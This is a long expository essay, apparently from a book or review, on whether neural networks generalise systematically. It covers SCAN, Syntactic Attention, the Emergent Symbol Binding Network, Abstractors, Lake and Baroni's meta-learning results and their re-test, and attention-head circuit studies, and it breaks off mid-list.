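Marcus's networks were small even for 1998. Nearly twenty years later, recurrent networks were translating between languages. These networks read a sequence one item at a time and carry a vector from each step to the next. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) tested whether they had become systematic.

They invented a miniature language called SCAN, in which 13 English words form 20,910 commands. The network must translate each command into a sequence of actions:

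```
jump                                  JUMP
jump left                             LTURN JUMP
turn left twice                       LTURN LTURN
jump around right                     RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP
jump opposite left and walk thrice    LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK
```

A few rules with variables generate all the answers. For example, the translation of "x twice" is the translation of x written twice, and the translation of "x after y" is the translation of y followed by that of x. Anyone who knows these rules and learns what "jump" means can carry out "jump twice" immediately.

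Lake and Baroni used pairs of recurrent networks, in which an encoder compresses the words of a command into a vector and a decoder turns the vector into actions, one at a time. Lake and Baroni tried 180 configurations, each with five sets of random starting weights, and split the commands into training and test sets in several ways.

In the **random split**, the networks trained on 80 per cent of the commands, chosen at random, and the best configuration got 99.8 per cent of the rest right. The configuration that did best across all the experiments scored almost as high. It got about 93 per cent right when trained on 4 per cent of the commands, but only 5 per cent when trained on 1 per cent. Vegner and colleagues suspect that the split tests no more than weak systematicity, because even a training set with 2 per cent of the commands contained every test command without "and" or "after" an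 average of eight times, often as part of a longer command.

In the length split, the networks were trained on commands that need up to 22 actions and tested on commands that need 24 to 48. The best configuration scored 20.8 per cent. Some failures came from stopping too early, and when Lake and Baroni forced the decoder to continue to the right length, the score rose to 60.2 per cent. It was still only 22.8 per cent on the 48-action commands.

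In the "jump" split, the training data contained "jump" only as a command on its own, but contained "walk", "run" and "look" in every combination. The best network configuration scored 1.2 per cent when tested on commands that combined "jump" with other words, such as "jump twice" and "jump opposite left and run twice".

The same test with "turn left" in place of "jump" gave 90.3 per cent accuracy. The network did better because the action LTURN is also part of the output for many other commands, such as "walk left", so the decoder was trained to produce it in different contexts. It was trained to produce JUMP only in response to the single word "jump", and every other training command trained it not to produce JUMP. Like the last digit in Marcus's task, JUMP never appeared in the relevant position of the output in training.

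Lake and Baroni also compared the vectors inside a network by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. "Run" had a similarity of 0.73 with "look" and 0.65 with "walk". The closest command to "jump" was "run", at 0.15. The network had not represented "jump" as similar to the other verbs, so what it had learned about them did not carry over to "jump".

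The network had arguably been given no evidence that "jump" was a verb like "walk", so Lake and Baroni added some longer "jump" commands to the training set. Accuracy on the remaining "jump" commands was 38.3 per cent with 8 added, 77.8 per cent with 16 and 88.4 per cent with 32. A learner that had found the rules would presumably have needed only one or two examples to see that they applied to "jump". The network improved gradually, as one would expect if it generalised by similarity.

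Even a network that had mastered nearly all the "turn left" commands made odd mistakes. It could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". This is a mild case of the gaps that Fodor and Pylyshyn expected in networks but not in people.

Follow-up studies largely confirmed the failure. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) strengthened the original conclusion with new splits that recombine familiar words. Convolutional networks reached 69.2 per cent on "jump", but *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) notes that their errors were unsystematic, which suggests they had not fully learned any of the rules. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) says recurrent networks generalise in a "fuzzy, similarity-based way", much as Fodor and Marcus had predicted.

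A high score on SCAN would not have settled the matter either. *Jump to better conclusions* (Bastings, Baroni and colleagues, 2018) showed that SCAN does not always test the kind of generalisation it was meant to. The paper reversed the task, asking networks to recover commands from actions, and found that doing well in one direction did not guarantee doing well in the other. Vegner and colleagues take this work to show that simple modelling tricks can produce good scores without structured representations.

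### Separating the meaning of a word from its place

The networks' failure on "jump" is not irrational. Russin, Jo and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics*, observe that a learner that has never seen "jump" with an adverb could reasonably conclude that "jump twice" is not a sentence. To generalise as people do, the network has to ignore a pattern in its training data. Russin and colleagues designed a network called Syntactic Attention that has difficulty using that pattern.

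The network computes two vectors for each word in the command. The semantic vector depends only on the word itself, so "jump" has the same one in every command. The syntactic vector comes from a recurrent network that reads the whole command in both directions, and it reflects the words on either side. At each step the decoder compares its own current state, s, with the syntactic vector hⱼ of every word to decide how much attention the word gets:

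αⱼ = exp(s·hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(s·hₖ)

It then sums the semantic vectors m₁, m₂ and so on, each multiplied by its word's share of attention, and chooses an action using only this sum, Σⱼ αⱼmⱼ.

This resembles attention in a transformer, except that the syntactic vectors act as keys and the semantic vectors act as values, whereas a transformer derives both from the same vectors. Given "walk twice", the decoder can learn to attend to the word before "twice" for two steps and produce WALK each time from that word's semantic vector. If it attends in the same way to "jump twice", it will use the semantic vector for "jump" to produce JUMP, which it learned to do from the one-word command.

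The table compares this network with earlier ones. The figures are percentages of test commands, and the first row gives the best configuration for each split.

| Network | Random | Length | "Turn left" | "Jump" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent networks in the original study | 99.8 | 20.8 | 90.3 | 1.2 |
| Later recurrent network with attention | 100.0 | 18.1 | 59.1 | 12.5 |
| The same, with a decoder that does not use its previous action | 100.0 | 17.8 | 90.8 | 0.7 |
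| Convolutional network | 100.0 | not reported | not reported | 69.2 |
| Syntactic Attention | 100.0 | 15.2 | 99.9 | 91.0 (median) |

To test whether the separation was responsible, Russin and colleagues weakened it. When they also passed the semantic vectors through a recurrent network, which let each vector carry information about neighbouring words, mean accuracy on "jump" was only 42.3 per cent. When they instead let syntactic information directly influence the choice of action, mean accuracy remained high, at 88.7 per cent. They suggest that the network largely ignored the extra information because the semantic vectors were easier to use. High accuracy therefore seems to require a representation of each word that excludes information about its neighbours, but not a complete separation of syntax from semantics.

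Results varied widely across the 25 runs, which differed only in their random starting weights. The median was 91.0 per cent and the mean was 78.4 per cent. Most runs were nearly perfect, but a few failed badly. A likely reason is that "jump" can still affect the syntactic stream, because the recurrent network has to read it to process the words around it. By Fodor and McLaughlin's standard, this architecture does not explain systematicity, since it can produce both systematic and unsystematic networks. It does make a systematic solution much more likely.

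The design did not help on the length split, where it scored slightly below an ordinary network. Separating the streams helps when a new word appears in a familiar position, but a long command requires the syntactic stream itself to do something new. The design also assumes that a word's translation never depends on its neighbours, which is true in SCAN but not for "bucket" in "kicked the bucket". Russin and colleagues doubt that the brain separates syntax and semantics so strictly.

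### A controller that never receives the objects

Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020), in *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory*, enforced a stricter separation. Their Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN) solves puzzles about sequences of images. An encoder turns each image into a vector, and a recurrent network called the controller has to learn the rule and give the answer. The controller never receives the image vectors. The two parts interact only through a memory with two columns, one for keys and one for values.

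For each image in turn, the network goes through these steps:

1. The encoder turns the image into a vector.
2. The controller takes in whatever key the memory returned for the previous image, and produces a new key.
3. The memory compares the new image vector with every image vector already in the value column, using dot products. It converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, as in attention.
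4. The memory returns the sum of the stored keys, each multiplied by its share. It adds a confidence value, which indicates how good the match was. The controller will receive these at the next step.
5. The memory stores the controller's new key and the new image vector side by side in a fresh row.

After the last image, the controller has one more step in which to use the final key, and then it answers.

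Suppose the images are a star, a moon and another star. The controller writes one key beside the star and a different one beside the moon. If the star's vector is (2, 0) and the moon's is (0, 2), the second star has a dot product of 4 with the first star and 0 with the moon, so 98 per cent of what the memory returns is the first key. In effect, the controller receives a signal that the third image matches the first. A cat, a dog and another cat would produce practically the same signal, so a rule the controller learns from stars and moons will also work for cats and dogs.

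This is indirection, but the memory uses the content to fetch the variable, which is the reverse of what a program does.

Webb and colleagues used 100 images of written characters and four tasks:

- **Same or different:** decide whether two images match.
- **Matching relations:** given a pair of images, choose which of two other pairs has the same relation, so that a pair of identical images goes with another identical pair.
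- **Completing a set:** a row of three images appears again in a different order with one missing, and the network picks the missing one from four.
- **Completing a pattern:** a row follows the pattern ABA, ABB or AAA, and the network picks the image that completes a second row in the same way. Marcus had used similar patterns, with syllables, to test infants.

In the hardest condition, the networks trained on two images in the first task and five in the others, then had to solve problems made entirely from other images. The table shows their average percentage accuracy over ten runs.

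| Task | Chance | ESBN | Transformer | Neural Turing Machine | Recurrent network | Relation Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same or different | 50 | 100.0 | 72.3 | 53.3 | 54.8 | 66.8 |
| Matching relations | 50 | 95.0 | 79.8 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 79.6 |
| Completing a set | 25 | 99.7 | 32.1 | 34.0 | 34.8 | 26.5 |
| Completing a pattern | 25 | 99.2 | 67.1 | 64.9 | 62.5 | 41.4 |

The Neural Turing Machine is the most informative comparison because it also has an external memory that it can search by content. But its controller receives the image vectors directly, and its memory does not separate keys from values. *A Memory-Augmented Neural Network Model of Abstract Rule Learning* (2020), which introduces the ESBN and tests it on a related task, finds that the Neural Turing Machine did only slightly better there than a recurrent network without a memory. It concludes that the important feature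 is the division of the memory into two parts, one of which refers to the other.

Two further results support the idea that the ESBN's rule is independent of the images. When Webb and colleagues used an untrained encoder with random weights, the ESBN still scored between 93.8 and 100 per cent in the hardest condition, while the transformer fell to roughly chance on all four tasks. The second result is evidence about representations as well as behaviour. When they examined the keys in a network that had learned to complete sets, they found that it wrote almost the same keys for the first three images whether the images were familiar or new, as if the keys meant "first image", "second image" and "third image".

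However, the separation enforced by the two-column memory does not fully explain the ESBN's scores in the table, which all depend on a technique called temporal context normalisation. This technique rescales the image vectors in each problem relative to one another. Without it, the ESBN scored 50 per cent on "same or different" even when it had trained on all 100 images, and 51 per cent on matching relations in the hardest condition, though it still scored 95.2 per cent on completing patterns. The comparison with the other networks is fair, because nearly all of them benefited from the technique too.

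The confidence value was also essential for the "same or different" task. When the second image arrives, the memory contains only one row, so that row gets a share of 100 per cent whether or not the images match. The controller therefore receives the same key in both cases, and only the confidence value differs. Without it, accuracy was 50 per cent. Webb and colleagues could also solve the problem by starting each sequence with a learned default entry in the memory, so that the first image's row no longer got the whole share automatically.

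The other networks did far better when they trained on more images. With 15 images instead of two or five, the transformer scored between 92.0 and 100 per cent on the four tasks, and the Neural Turing Machine between 93.9 and 96.8 per cent. More varied training can therefore provide much of the benefit of a special design, though the ESBN has the advantage of needing very little variety.

The ESBN comes closer than Syntactic Attention to what Fodor and McLaughlin wanted. A classical grammar can contain a rule that lets John come first but not second. The ESBN's controller could hardly learn such an exception, because nothing it receives identifies John. Exceptions could arise only indirectly, for instance if the memory confused two images because their vectors were too similar. But the designers built in this restriction, so the ESBN does not show that ordinary learning would produce it.

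Webb and colleagues describe the symbols as "emergent" because the controller learns its own keys and the network contains no explicit symbolic machinery. The description fits the keys, but the designers built in the binding of keys to values, so an implementationalist could reasonably say that they gave the network variables and left it to learn labels for them.

### Pointers in the brain and in attention

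*Indirection and symbol-like processing in the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia* (2013), by Trent Kriete and colleagues, describes an earlier model that applied indirection to the brain. In this model, one group of neurons acts as a pointer to another by controlling when the other group's activity can pass through. The pointing group can therefore stand for a role without encoding the filler. According to Webb and colleagues, the model generalised to a significant degree to new combinations of roles and fillers. Kriete's group say that it approximates a key component of symbol processing, and that it shares people's flexibility and some of their limitations.

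Altabaa, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Abstractors and relational cross-attention*, built a similar restriction into the transformer. The Abstractor computes the shares of attention, aᵢⱼ, from the objects in the usual way. But it replaces the value vectors, which would describe the objects, with vectors s₁, s₂ and so on that only identify their positions:

Aᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼsⱼ

Suppose the input is "John, Mary, John", and the third position divides its attention equally between the first and third. The result is ½s₁ + ½s₃, and it would be the same for "Ahmed, Ann, Ahmed" if the layer also matched the two Ahmeds. Altabaa and colleagues compare these vectors to the x in y = x², which refers to a number without specifying it. They call the restriction a relational bottleneck because only information about how objects are related can pass through.

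The bottleneck limits what a layer passes on but not how it compares objects. The layer must still learn its queries and keys from examples, and they may not give suitable scores for objects unlike any in training. The experiments mostly do not test whether they do. In one, the networks learned to sort lists of ten objects drawn from a set of 48. The Abstractor needed far fewer examples than a standard transformer, and fewer than a control network that was identical except that it used ordinary attention where the Abstractor has the bottleneck. But the test lists contained the same 48 objects as the training lists, so the result does not show that the Abstractor can extend the rule to new objects.

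In another experiment, Altabaa and colleagues first trained the networks on a slightly different ordering of the same objects. This helped the Abstractor learn the new ordering faster but did not help the transformer. The researchers think the transformer's knowledge of the old ordering was mixed up with the features of the objects, which made it hard to reuse.

Sorting depends entirely on relations, so the bottleneck discards nothing that the network needs. Most tasks also depend on the objects themselves. To solve 5z + 2 = 9, for example, a network must know which numbers appear in the equation as well as how they are arranged. For problems like this, Altabaa and colleagues added the Abstractor to an ordinary encoder, so that information about the objects could bypass the bottleneck. The combination outperformed standard transformers, including one of about the same size, on all five kinds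 of mathematics problem. The biggest improvement came from a version that chooses each identifying vector partly by the object's features, which, as they acknowledge, weakens the bottleneck. *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (2023) also allows for designs that combine relational attention with the ordinary kind.

The same trade-off affects the ESBN. Its controller could not learn to treat "married to" differently from "loves", or to follow a rule such as "choose the red one", because it receives no information about meaning or colour. Such a network generalises perfectly only when content is irrelevant to the task, which someone has to know in advance. Webb and colleagues leave open whether the strict division limits the rules the network can learn, and suggest that a softer one might be better. They also admit that their puzzles, which show one character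 in each image, are simpler than others in the field, and that complex scenes would require a way of attending to one object at a time.

### From small networks to pretrained ones

All these scores come from small networks that started with random weights and learned a single task or a few closely related ones. They belong to the history of the dispute and do not show what current language models can do. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, conclude that new architectures alone did not solve the problem, because networks trained on perfectly systematic data could still fail to generalise systematically. That seems right about general-purpose architectures such as the transformer, but the purpose-built networks did generalise, though only where the task suited the restriction.

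Griffiths and colleagues find the evidence from large language models much more positive. These models can combine ideas that probably never appeared together in their training, and write fluently in programming languages, which are symbol systems. Griffiths and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to scale and partly to meta-learning, which trains a network on many different tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. They note that small changes in wording or spelling can still affect a model's behaviour in unexpected ways.

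Pretraining also changes what SCAN measures. The "jump" split tested systematicity because the network had been trained on "jump" only in isolation. A pretrained language model has already processed many sentences that combine "jump" with "twice", "left" and "after". It may carry out "jump twice" correctly because it has learned a general rule or because it has learned how English speakers use those words. Replacing "jump" with an invented word such as "dax" would remove some of this advantage, but the model would still have learned from other verbs what "twice" does, and its training text could include many examples of people using a word they had just learned.

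## Meta-learning for compositionality and its re-test

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, trained a transformer on 100,000 miniature languages built from the same few words. Each language gave the words new meanings, so the network could not store the meaning of a word such as "dax" in its weights. Instead, it received some examples from each language and a new phrase to translate, and had to work out the language from the examples. Lake and Baroni called this method meta-learning for compositionality (MLC) and said that it met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Goodale and Mascarenhas re-tested the network and concluded that it did not meet the challenge.

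### One item worked by hand

In each language, four words name colours and three are functions that repeat or rearrange the colours of the words around them. The 14 examples below are for the language Lake and Baroni used to test both people and networks. Y, R, P and G stand for yellow, red, pink and green circles.

| Type of example | Examples |
|---|---|
| Single words | gazzer → G; fep → R; dax → Y; blicket → P |
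| "wif" | dax wif → YYY; blicket wif → PPP |
| "zup" | fep zup dax → RYR; blicket zup fep → PRP |
| "kiki" | dax kiki blicket → PY; blicket kiki fep → RP |
| Combinations | blicket kiki fep wif → RRRP; blicket wif kiki fep → RPPP; fep zup dax kiki blicket → PRYR; fep kiki dax zup blicket → YPYR |

One of the ten test phrases, or queries, is "gazzer zup fep kiki dax wif". A reader can solve it as follows:

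1. "Wif" repeats the colour before it three times, so "dax wif" is YYY.
2. "Zup" puts the first colour on both sides of the second, so "gazzer zup fep" is GRG.
3. "Kiki" puts whatever follows it first. It applies last, because "blicket kiki fep wif" gives RRRP. If "wif" applied last, the answer would be RPRPRP.
4. The whole phrase is therefore YYY followed by GRG, or YYYGRG.

"Gazzer" appears only on its own in the examples, much as "jump" did in the training data for SCAN's "jump" split. The answer also has six circles, while the longest answer in the examples has four.

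The network receives the query and all the examples as one string:

`gazzer zup fep kiki dax wif | dax → Y | fep zup dax → RYR | …`

An encoder reads the string and a decoder produces the colours one by one. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on each answer. At test the weights stay fixed, so the network can learn about a new language only through in-context learning, in which what it learns is held in its activity while it processes the string.

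A program generated the training languages at random, choosing which words named colours, which were functions, and what each function did. Lake and Baroni excluded the test language from training, along with every version that differed only in its words or colours. But as Goodale and Mascarenhas point out, each of the test language's three functions could still appear separately in other training languages.

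### How people did

Lake and Baroni tested people, which Fodor and Pylyshyn had not done. They recruited 30 participants online and analysed the answers of 25, after excluding five who failed attention checks. Participants learned each function from two examples and then studied the combinations. The examples stayed on the screen during the test, so the task did not depend on memory.

People answered correctly 80.7 per cent of the time, and 72.5 per cent of the time when the answer was longer than any they had studied. In about a quarter of their errors, they turned each word into exactly one circle, as if "wif" were another colour. In 23.3 per cent of the errors involving "kiki", they kept the colours in the order of the words, for example answering RG instead of GR for "fep kiki gazzer".

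A separate group of 29 people guessed the meanings of seven phrases without seeing any examples. Seventeen of them used one circle per word, kept the order of the words and gave every phrase a different meaning. Lake and Baroni concluded that people mostly follow rules in the way Fodor and Pylyshyn described, but also have preferences that sometimes lead them away from the rules.

### The networks and their scores

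Lake and Baroni trained several versions of a transformer with about 1.4 million weights. One version trained only on correct answers. The main version trained on correct answers 80 per cent of the time and on imitations of human errors the other 20 per cent. A "joint" version also trained on people's free guesses, and a "copy only" version trained only to repeat answers already in the examples.

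The table gives average accuracy on the ten queries and two log-likelihoods, which measure how well each model predicted people's responses. A log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to people's actual answers, so values closer to zero are better. For the free guesses, Lake and Baroni trained the models on some participants and tested them on others.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Fit to people's answers | Fit to people's free guesses |
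|---|---|---|---|
| MLC, correct answers only | 93.6 | −496.9 | −1,218.3 |
| MLC | 92.9 | −358.1 | −693.1 |
| MLC, joint | 96.8 | −349.2 | −635.7 |
| MLC, copy only | not reported | −1,586.4 | −1,341.4 |
| Transformer trained only on the 14 examples | 0 | −1,264.7 | not tested |
| Symbolic rules with random slips | not applicable | −538.8 | not tested |
| Symbolic rules with human-like slips | not applicable | −357.2 | −1,008.5 |

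The best run of the main version answered all ten queries correctly. The transformer trained only on the 14 examples got none right in any of its ten runs, even though Lake and Baroni chose the stopping point that suited it best. The copy-only network had the same architecture and saw the same examples as the others. It lacked only practice at combining words in new ways, and it predicted people's answers far worse.

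The network's resemblance to people is weaker evidence. When Lake and Baroni sampled answers from the main network rather than taking its best one, 82.4 per cent were correct, close to the 80.7 per cent for people. But they had set the proportion of errors in the training data to match human accuracy and chosen which kinds of error to include. A symbolic model with the same kinds of error predicted people's answers equally well. The network did better on the free guesses, where it could learn from other participants' responses while the symbolic model had only three fixed preferences.

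A further experiment with 22 people showed how much the network's resemblance to people depends on training. People usually give a new word a new meaning, but less often after seeing exceptions. The participants followed this preference in 68.2 per cent of their responses, and the joint network did so in 98.0 per cent. A network trained on these same participants did so in 68.6 per cent. Lake and Baroni acknowledge that MLC "must be optimized for the kinds of generalizations it will be asked to make".

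They nevertheless claimed to have answered the 1988 challenge, because a standard network without added symbolic machinery had become as systematic as people. They also adapted the method to SCAN by shuffling the meanings of its words during training. This cut the error rate on the "jump" split from 99.27 to 0.22 per cent, but the network got every answer wrong on the length split. They explained these results by saying that the method works when a new language resembles the training languages, even if the query is unlike the examples given for that language, but not when the language is of a new kind.

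### Goodale and Mascarenhas's re-test

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested whether the network was systematic even within that limit. They used the best run of the version trained only on correct answers, and looked for failures of systematicity across phrases of one language, across versions of a language that differ only in words and colours, and across languages with different rules.

The first level of the re-test used the original examples with 100 randomly generated queries. Each query was tried with every pairing of words and colours. The network answered 51 queries correctly under every pairing, 24 under some pairings and 25 under none.

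Some of the 25 may have been ambiguous. Lake and Baroni note that two rules can sometimes apply at the same point, though not in their own test phrases. A network that grouped the words differently from the official grammar could then follow a rule and still be wrong every time. Ambiguity does not easily explain the 24 mixed results, because the correct grouping should not depend on which colours the words name.

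Goodale and Mascarenhas examined one failure closely. In the vocabulary used above, it concerns these two phrases:

```
gazzer zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif     →  GGGGGG
dax zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif        →  GGGYGY
```

The first was among Lake and Baroni's queries, and the network got it right. The second has the same structure and differs only in its first word, yet the network often got it wrong. Across 4,320 pairings of words and colours, it answered correctly 46 per cent of the time. Lake suggested privately that the order of the examples might be causing the errors, so Goodale and Mascarenhas shuffled them, and accuracy rose to 64 per cent. If answers that fit another way of grouping the words also count as correct, the two scores become 70 and 86 per cent.

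The improvement is not enough to support the claim of systematicity. The order of the examples carries no information about the language, and the network had trained on examples in random order, so it had ample opportunity to learn to ignore the order.

At the second level, accuracy on this phrase also depended on which colour the held-out word named:

| Colour of the held-out word | Accuracy, fixed order (%) | Accuracy, shuffled order (%) |
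|---|---|---|
| Green | 62.1 | 73.5 |
| Blue | 56.1 | 59.7 |
| Red | 53.8 | 75.8 |
| Purple | 50.3 | 69.0 |
| Pink | 38.5 | 67.4 |
| Yellow | 16.1 | 41.4 |

A network that had learned general rules should not do worse with yellow. This one had apparently learned an operation that depends partly on content.

In the third test, Goodale and Mascarenhas changed the rule itself, from "repeat three times" to "repeat n times" for different values of n. The functions in training always produced between two and eight circles. The network could learn a rule within that range, though its accuracy fell as n increased. It failed when n was 1 or 9, even when the query was identical to one of the examples and it only had to copy the answer.

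These results fit with Lake and Baroni's earlier report that their best networks scored over 99 per cent on 26 functions that had never appeared in training. Each of those functions produced eight circles, so the networks only had to produce new arrangements of a familiar length.

Length could also account for some of the failures. No answer in training was longer than eight circles, so the decoder had never produced a ninth. It may have had trouble with larger values of n for the same reason. With n = 6, the phrase "gazzer zup fep kiki dax wif" needs nine circles. Such a failure would reflect a limit on output length and need not mean that the network had failed to learn the rule.

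That defence does not cover n = 1, where the rule leaves a colour unchanged. It also does not cover a further experiment in which Goodale and Mascarenhas trained new networks on different mixtures of functions. One network trained without any functions of length 4 could not reliably learn to repeat a colour four times, although it could handle shorter and longer repetitions. It had presumably produced four-circle answers in training by joining shorter pieces. A person who understood "repeat three times" and "repeat five times" would have little trouble with "repeat four times".

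Neither Lake and Baroni nor Goodale and Mascarenhas gave the new tests to people. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better than the model, and think that anyone claiming human-like systematicity should test this. The comparison matters because Lake and Baroni's participants made errors on almost a fifth of the original queries. Fodor and Pylyshyn's defenders would attribute such errors to inattention or other limits on performance. People might also do worse on some phrases than on others of the same form, but it would be surprising if they did worse whenever a word meant yellow.

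*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* also reports failures on Lake and Baroni's 200 validation languages, which they had used to monitor training. Apart from the choice of words and colours, 179 of these languages used a combination of functions that had already occurred in training, so high average scores could reflect memory for familiar combinations. On the three worst languages, the network got 41, 52 and 54 per cent of its answers right.

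In the worst case, the network had only one example of a word meaning "twice", in which it followed a word meaning "thrice" and the two together turned one circle into six. Other examples made the meaning of "thrice" clear, so the other word had to mean "twice", but the network tended to treat it as another "thrice". The paper seems to have used the version trained on imitated human errors, so some mistakes were to be expected. However, those imitated errors did not include confusing one function with another, and the network's accuracy of 41 per cent is far below the 80 per cent of training answers that were correct.

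### The defence from practice

Neither Lake nor Baroni appears to have published a reply to the re-test. The nearest thing to a general defence is *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice* (2024), in which Kazuki Irie and Lake argue that researchers have underestimated networks by training them on one thing and testing them on another. Ordinary training gives a network no reward for combining familiar parts in new ways and little chance to practise it, while MLC provides both.

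They concede that a network that has learned to combine words in one kind of task will probably not do so in a very different one, and that a researcher usually has to design the practice. They suggest training larger models on more varied problems, but regard this as an open challenge. The failure at four repetitions is a harder case than the ones they discuss, because the missing rule lay between rules the network had practised.

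Goodale and Mascarenhas also think that "meta-learning" is a misleading name. In some other forms of meta-learning, a network continues to adjust its weights when it encounters a new task, and an engineer can add new symbols to its vocabulary. An MLC network has fixed weights and a fixed vocabulary, so they would call its training a kind of pretraining. Irie and Lake, however, treat learning through a network's activity instead of its weights as a long-established form of meta-learning. The network cannot produce a colour outside its original vocabulary, as Lake and Baroni also acknowledge.

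*Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that practice can help outside language. In its puzzles, shapes on a grid move, rotate, flip, grow or change colour. In one puzzle, an object might move down if it is L-shaped, flip if it is green, and grow if it is near a certain other object. The examples show each change alone and in pairs, and the model has to apply all three at once.

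A transformer with 5.7 million weights, trained with MLC, solved 78.3 per cent of the puzzles and averaged 86.7 per cent over four splits of the data. The test used combinations of changes that had not occurred in training. When Mondorf and colleagues removed the paired examples, however, the average fell to 21.0 per cent, so the network depended heavily on seeing partial combinations first.

The general-purpose language models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini scored between 0.5 and 2.7 per cent on the same puzzles. A model with 8 billion weights, specialised for grid puzzles, scored 0.7 per cent, but reached 78.2 per cent after further training on the examples given with the test puzzles. This supports the argument from practice, because the extra training changed neither the architecture nor the task.

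Language models may get some of this practice from ordinary text. Irie and Lake point out that writers often introduce a new term and then use it in new combinations, so a model that predicts the next word benefits from learning the term immediately. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning in humans and neural networks* reports that large language models and meta-trained networks can generalise compositionally in context, where ordinary learning in the weights fails.

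In 2023, Lake and Baroni found that GPT-4 answered 58 per cent of their queries when it received them all together, with the examples sorted from shortest to longest. It scored 39 per cent when it received the queries one at a time, and 14 per cent when it received them together with everything in random order. GPT-4 is now several generations old, as are the language models that Mondorf and colleagues tested, so these scores don't show what current models can do. GPT-4's sensitivity to example order is the same kind of weakness that Goodale and Mascarenhas found in the small network.

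### Whether behaviour can answer the challenge

Even if more practice removed all these failures, Goodale and Mascarenhas would not consider the challenge met, because passing every test is not an explanation. They complain that Lake and Baroni never say how their training guarantees systematicity, or what explains it when it appears.

Lake and Baroni can offer a partial explanation, which is that their networks, unlike the copy-only network, practised on new combinations. This is the sort of developmental account Chalmers wanted from connectionists. But a program with unrestricted rules generated the practice languages, so the languages were themselves systematic. If the program had generated languages in which "dax" could come before "zup" but never after it, the same training would presumably have rewarded the network for learning that restriction. The explanation therefore moves the question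 from the architecture to the learner's experience.

Lake and Baroni suggest that children, like their network, may improve through practice, since children get better at learning words and seem to become better at combining functions between infancy and preschool. They do not regard their training procedure as a realistic model of childhood, however, and Irie and Lake report that they know of no successful network trained on experience resembling a child's in content and quantity. Until someone builds one, the proposal explains how a network could become more systematic but leaves open how people do.

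Vegner and colleagues raise a different problem with behavioural evidence. They compare systematic representations to what linguists call competence, the underlying ability, and systematic behaviour to performance, which also depends on limits such as attention and memory. Success on a test is evidence of systematic representations only if the test requires them. Failure is not conclusive either, since a network may have them but fail to use them at a later stage.

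It is debatable whether Lake and Baroni's test requires the right ability. Within one language, "gazzer" appears only by itself before the network has to combine it with "zup", which looks like a test of strong systematicity on Hadley's scale. But over the whole of training, the network has processed "gazzer" in every position, with many different meanings. The test is therefore much weaker if one counts all 100,000 languages as the network's experience, rather than only the 14 examples. People also come to the test with years of language experience.

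The critics disagree about what would settle the matter. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* would accept either an inspection of the network's representations or a broad enough set of tests on unfamiliar kinds of problem. Vegner and colleagues think definitive proof requires looking inside the network. They think a network that behaved systematically without systematic representations would overcome the 1988 challenge, so looking inside could support connectionism. Goodale and Mascarenhas also want to know why a network that behaves systematically could not have turned out unsystematic.

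### Inside a small network

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, trained an even smaller transformer, with two encoder layers and two decoder layers, on a similar task. The model answered 98 per cent of new items correctly. They then traced which attention heads (the separate attention mechanisms within each layer) produced the answers.

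Suppose the examples say that A is red, D is pink, B is blue and C is green, and that "A S D" gives pink, red. The function S evidently swaps its arguments. The question is "B S C". In outline, the network proceeds as follows:

1. Each word in the examples picks up the position of its copy in the question. B gets "first" and C gets "third".
2. Each colour picks up the position of its word, so blue gets "first" and green gets "third".
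3. In the example of the function, each colour in the answer picks up the position of its word in the phrase. Pink gets "third" and red gets "first".
4. The decoder reads the positions in that answer from left to right. The first one is "third".
5. It finds the colour that has the same position in the question, which is green, and produces it. It then repeats the last two steps with "first" and produces blue.

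Pink and red matter only because of the positions attached to them. The network uses those positions to fetch green and blue. This is a form of indirection that nobody built into the network by hand.

Tang and colleagues also disabled the heads responsible for the first step, and others that did a similar job, and the heads that depended on them lost the information about position. They could change the network's answers predictably by editing its activity. These interventions are much better evidence of a structure-sensitive operation than the 98 per cent score, because they show that the network uses the positions to get its answers.

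A classicist could cite the result as an example of a network implementing variables, and a connectionist could reply that ordinary training produced them. But the study does not show how the 2023 network worked or why it had trouble with yellow. The smaller network's test items also came from the same family as its training items. A circuit that processes positions separately from colours explains why such a network can handle new combinations, but the network may still depend on training with the positions and lengths involved.

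## Attention heads that represent variables in language models

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri found their circuit in a network trained on a single kind of puzzle, whereas large language models learn mostly from ordinary text, which nobody designed to teach them about variables. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for something similar in Llama-3.1 70B, a publicly available model with 70 billion weights. They tested it on sequences of arbitrary tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB, like the syllables Marcus had played to infants. Given two complete examples and an incomplete third, the model completed the third correctly 95 per cent of the time.

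### One prompt through three stages

A typical prompt looks like this:

```
iac ^ ilege ^ iac
ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
ks ^ ixe ^
```

The right continuation is "ks". Yang and colleagues chose the tokens at random from the model's vocabulary, so nothing the model has learned about "ks" and "ixe" in particular should help. It has to use the pattern. According to Yang and colleagues, it does so with three types of attention head:

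1. In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads turn tokens into variables. At the second "iac", a head's query matches the key of the first "iac", because the tokens are the same. The value that comes back records only that the match was the first item in its example, which marks the third item as an A. In an ABB example the third item would match the second and become a B.
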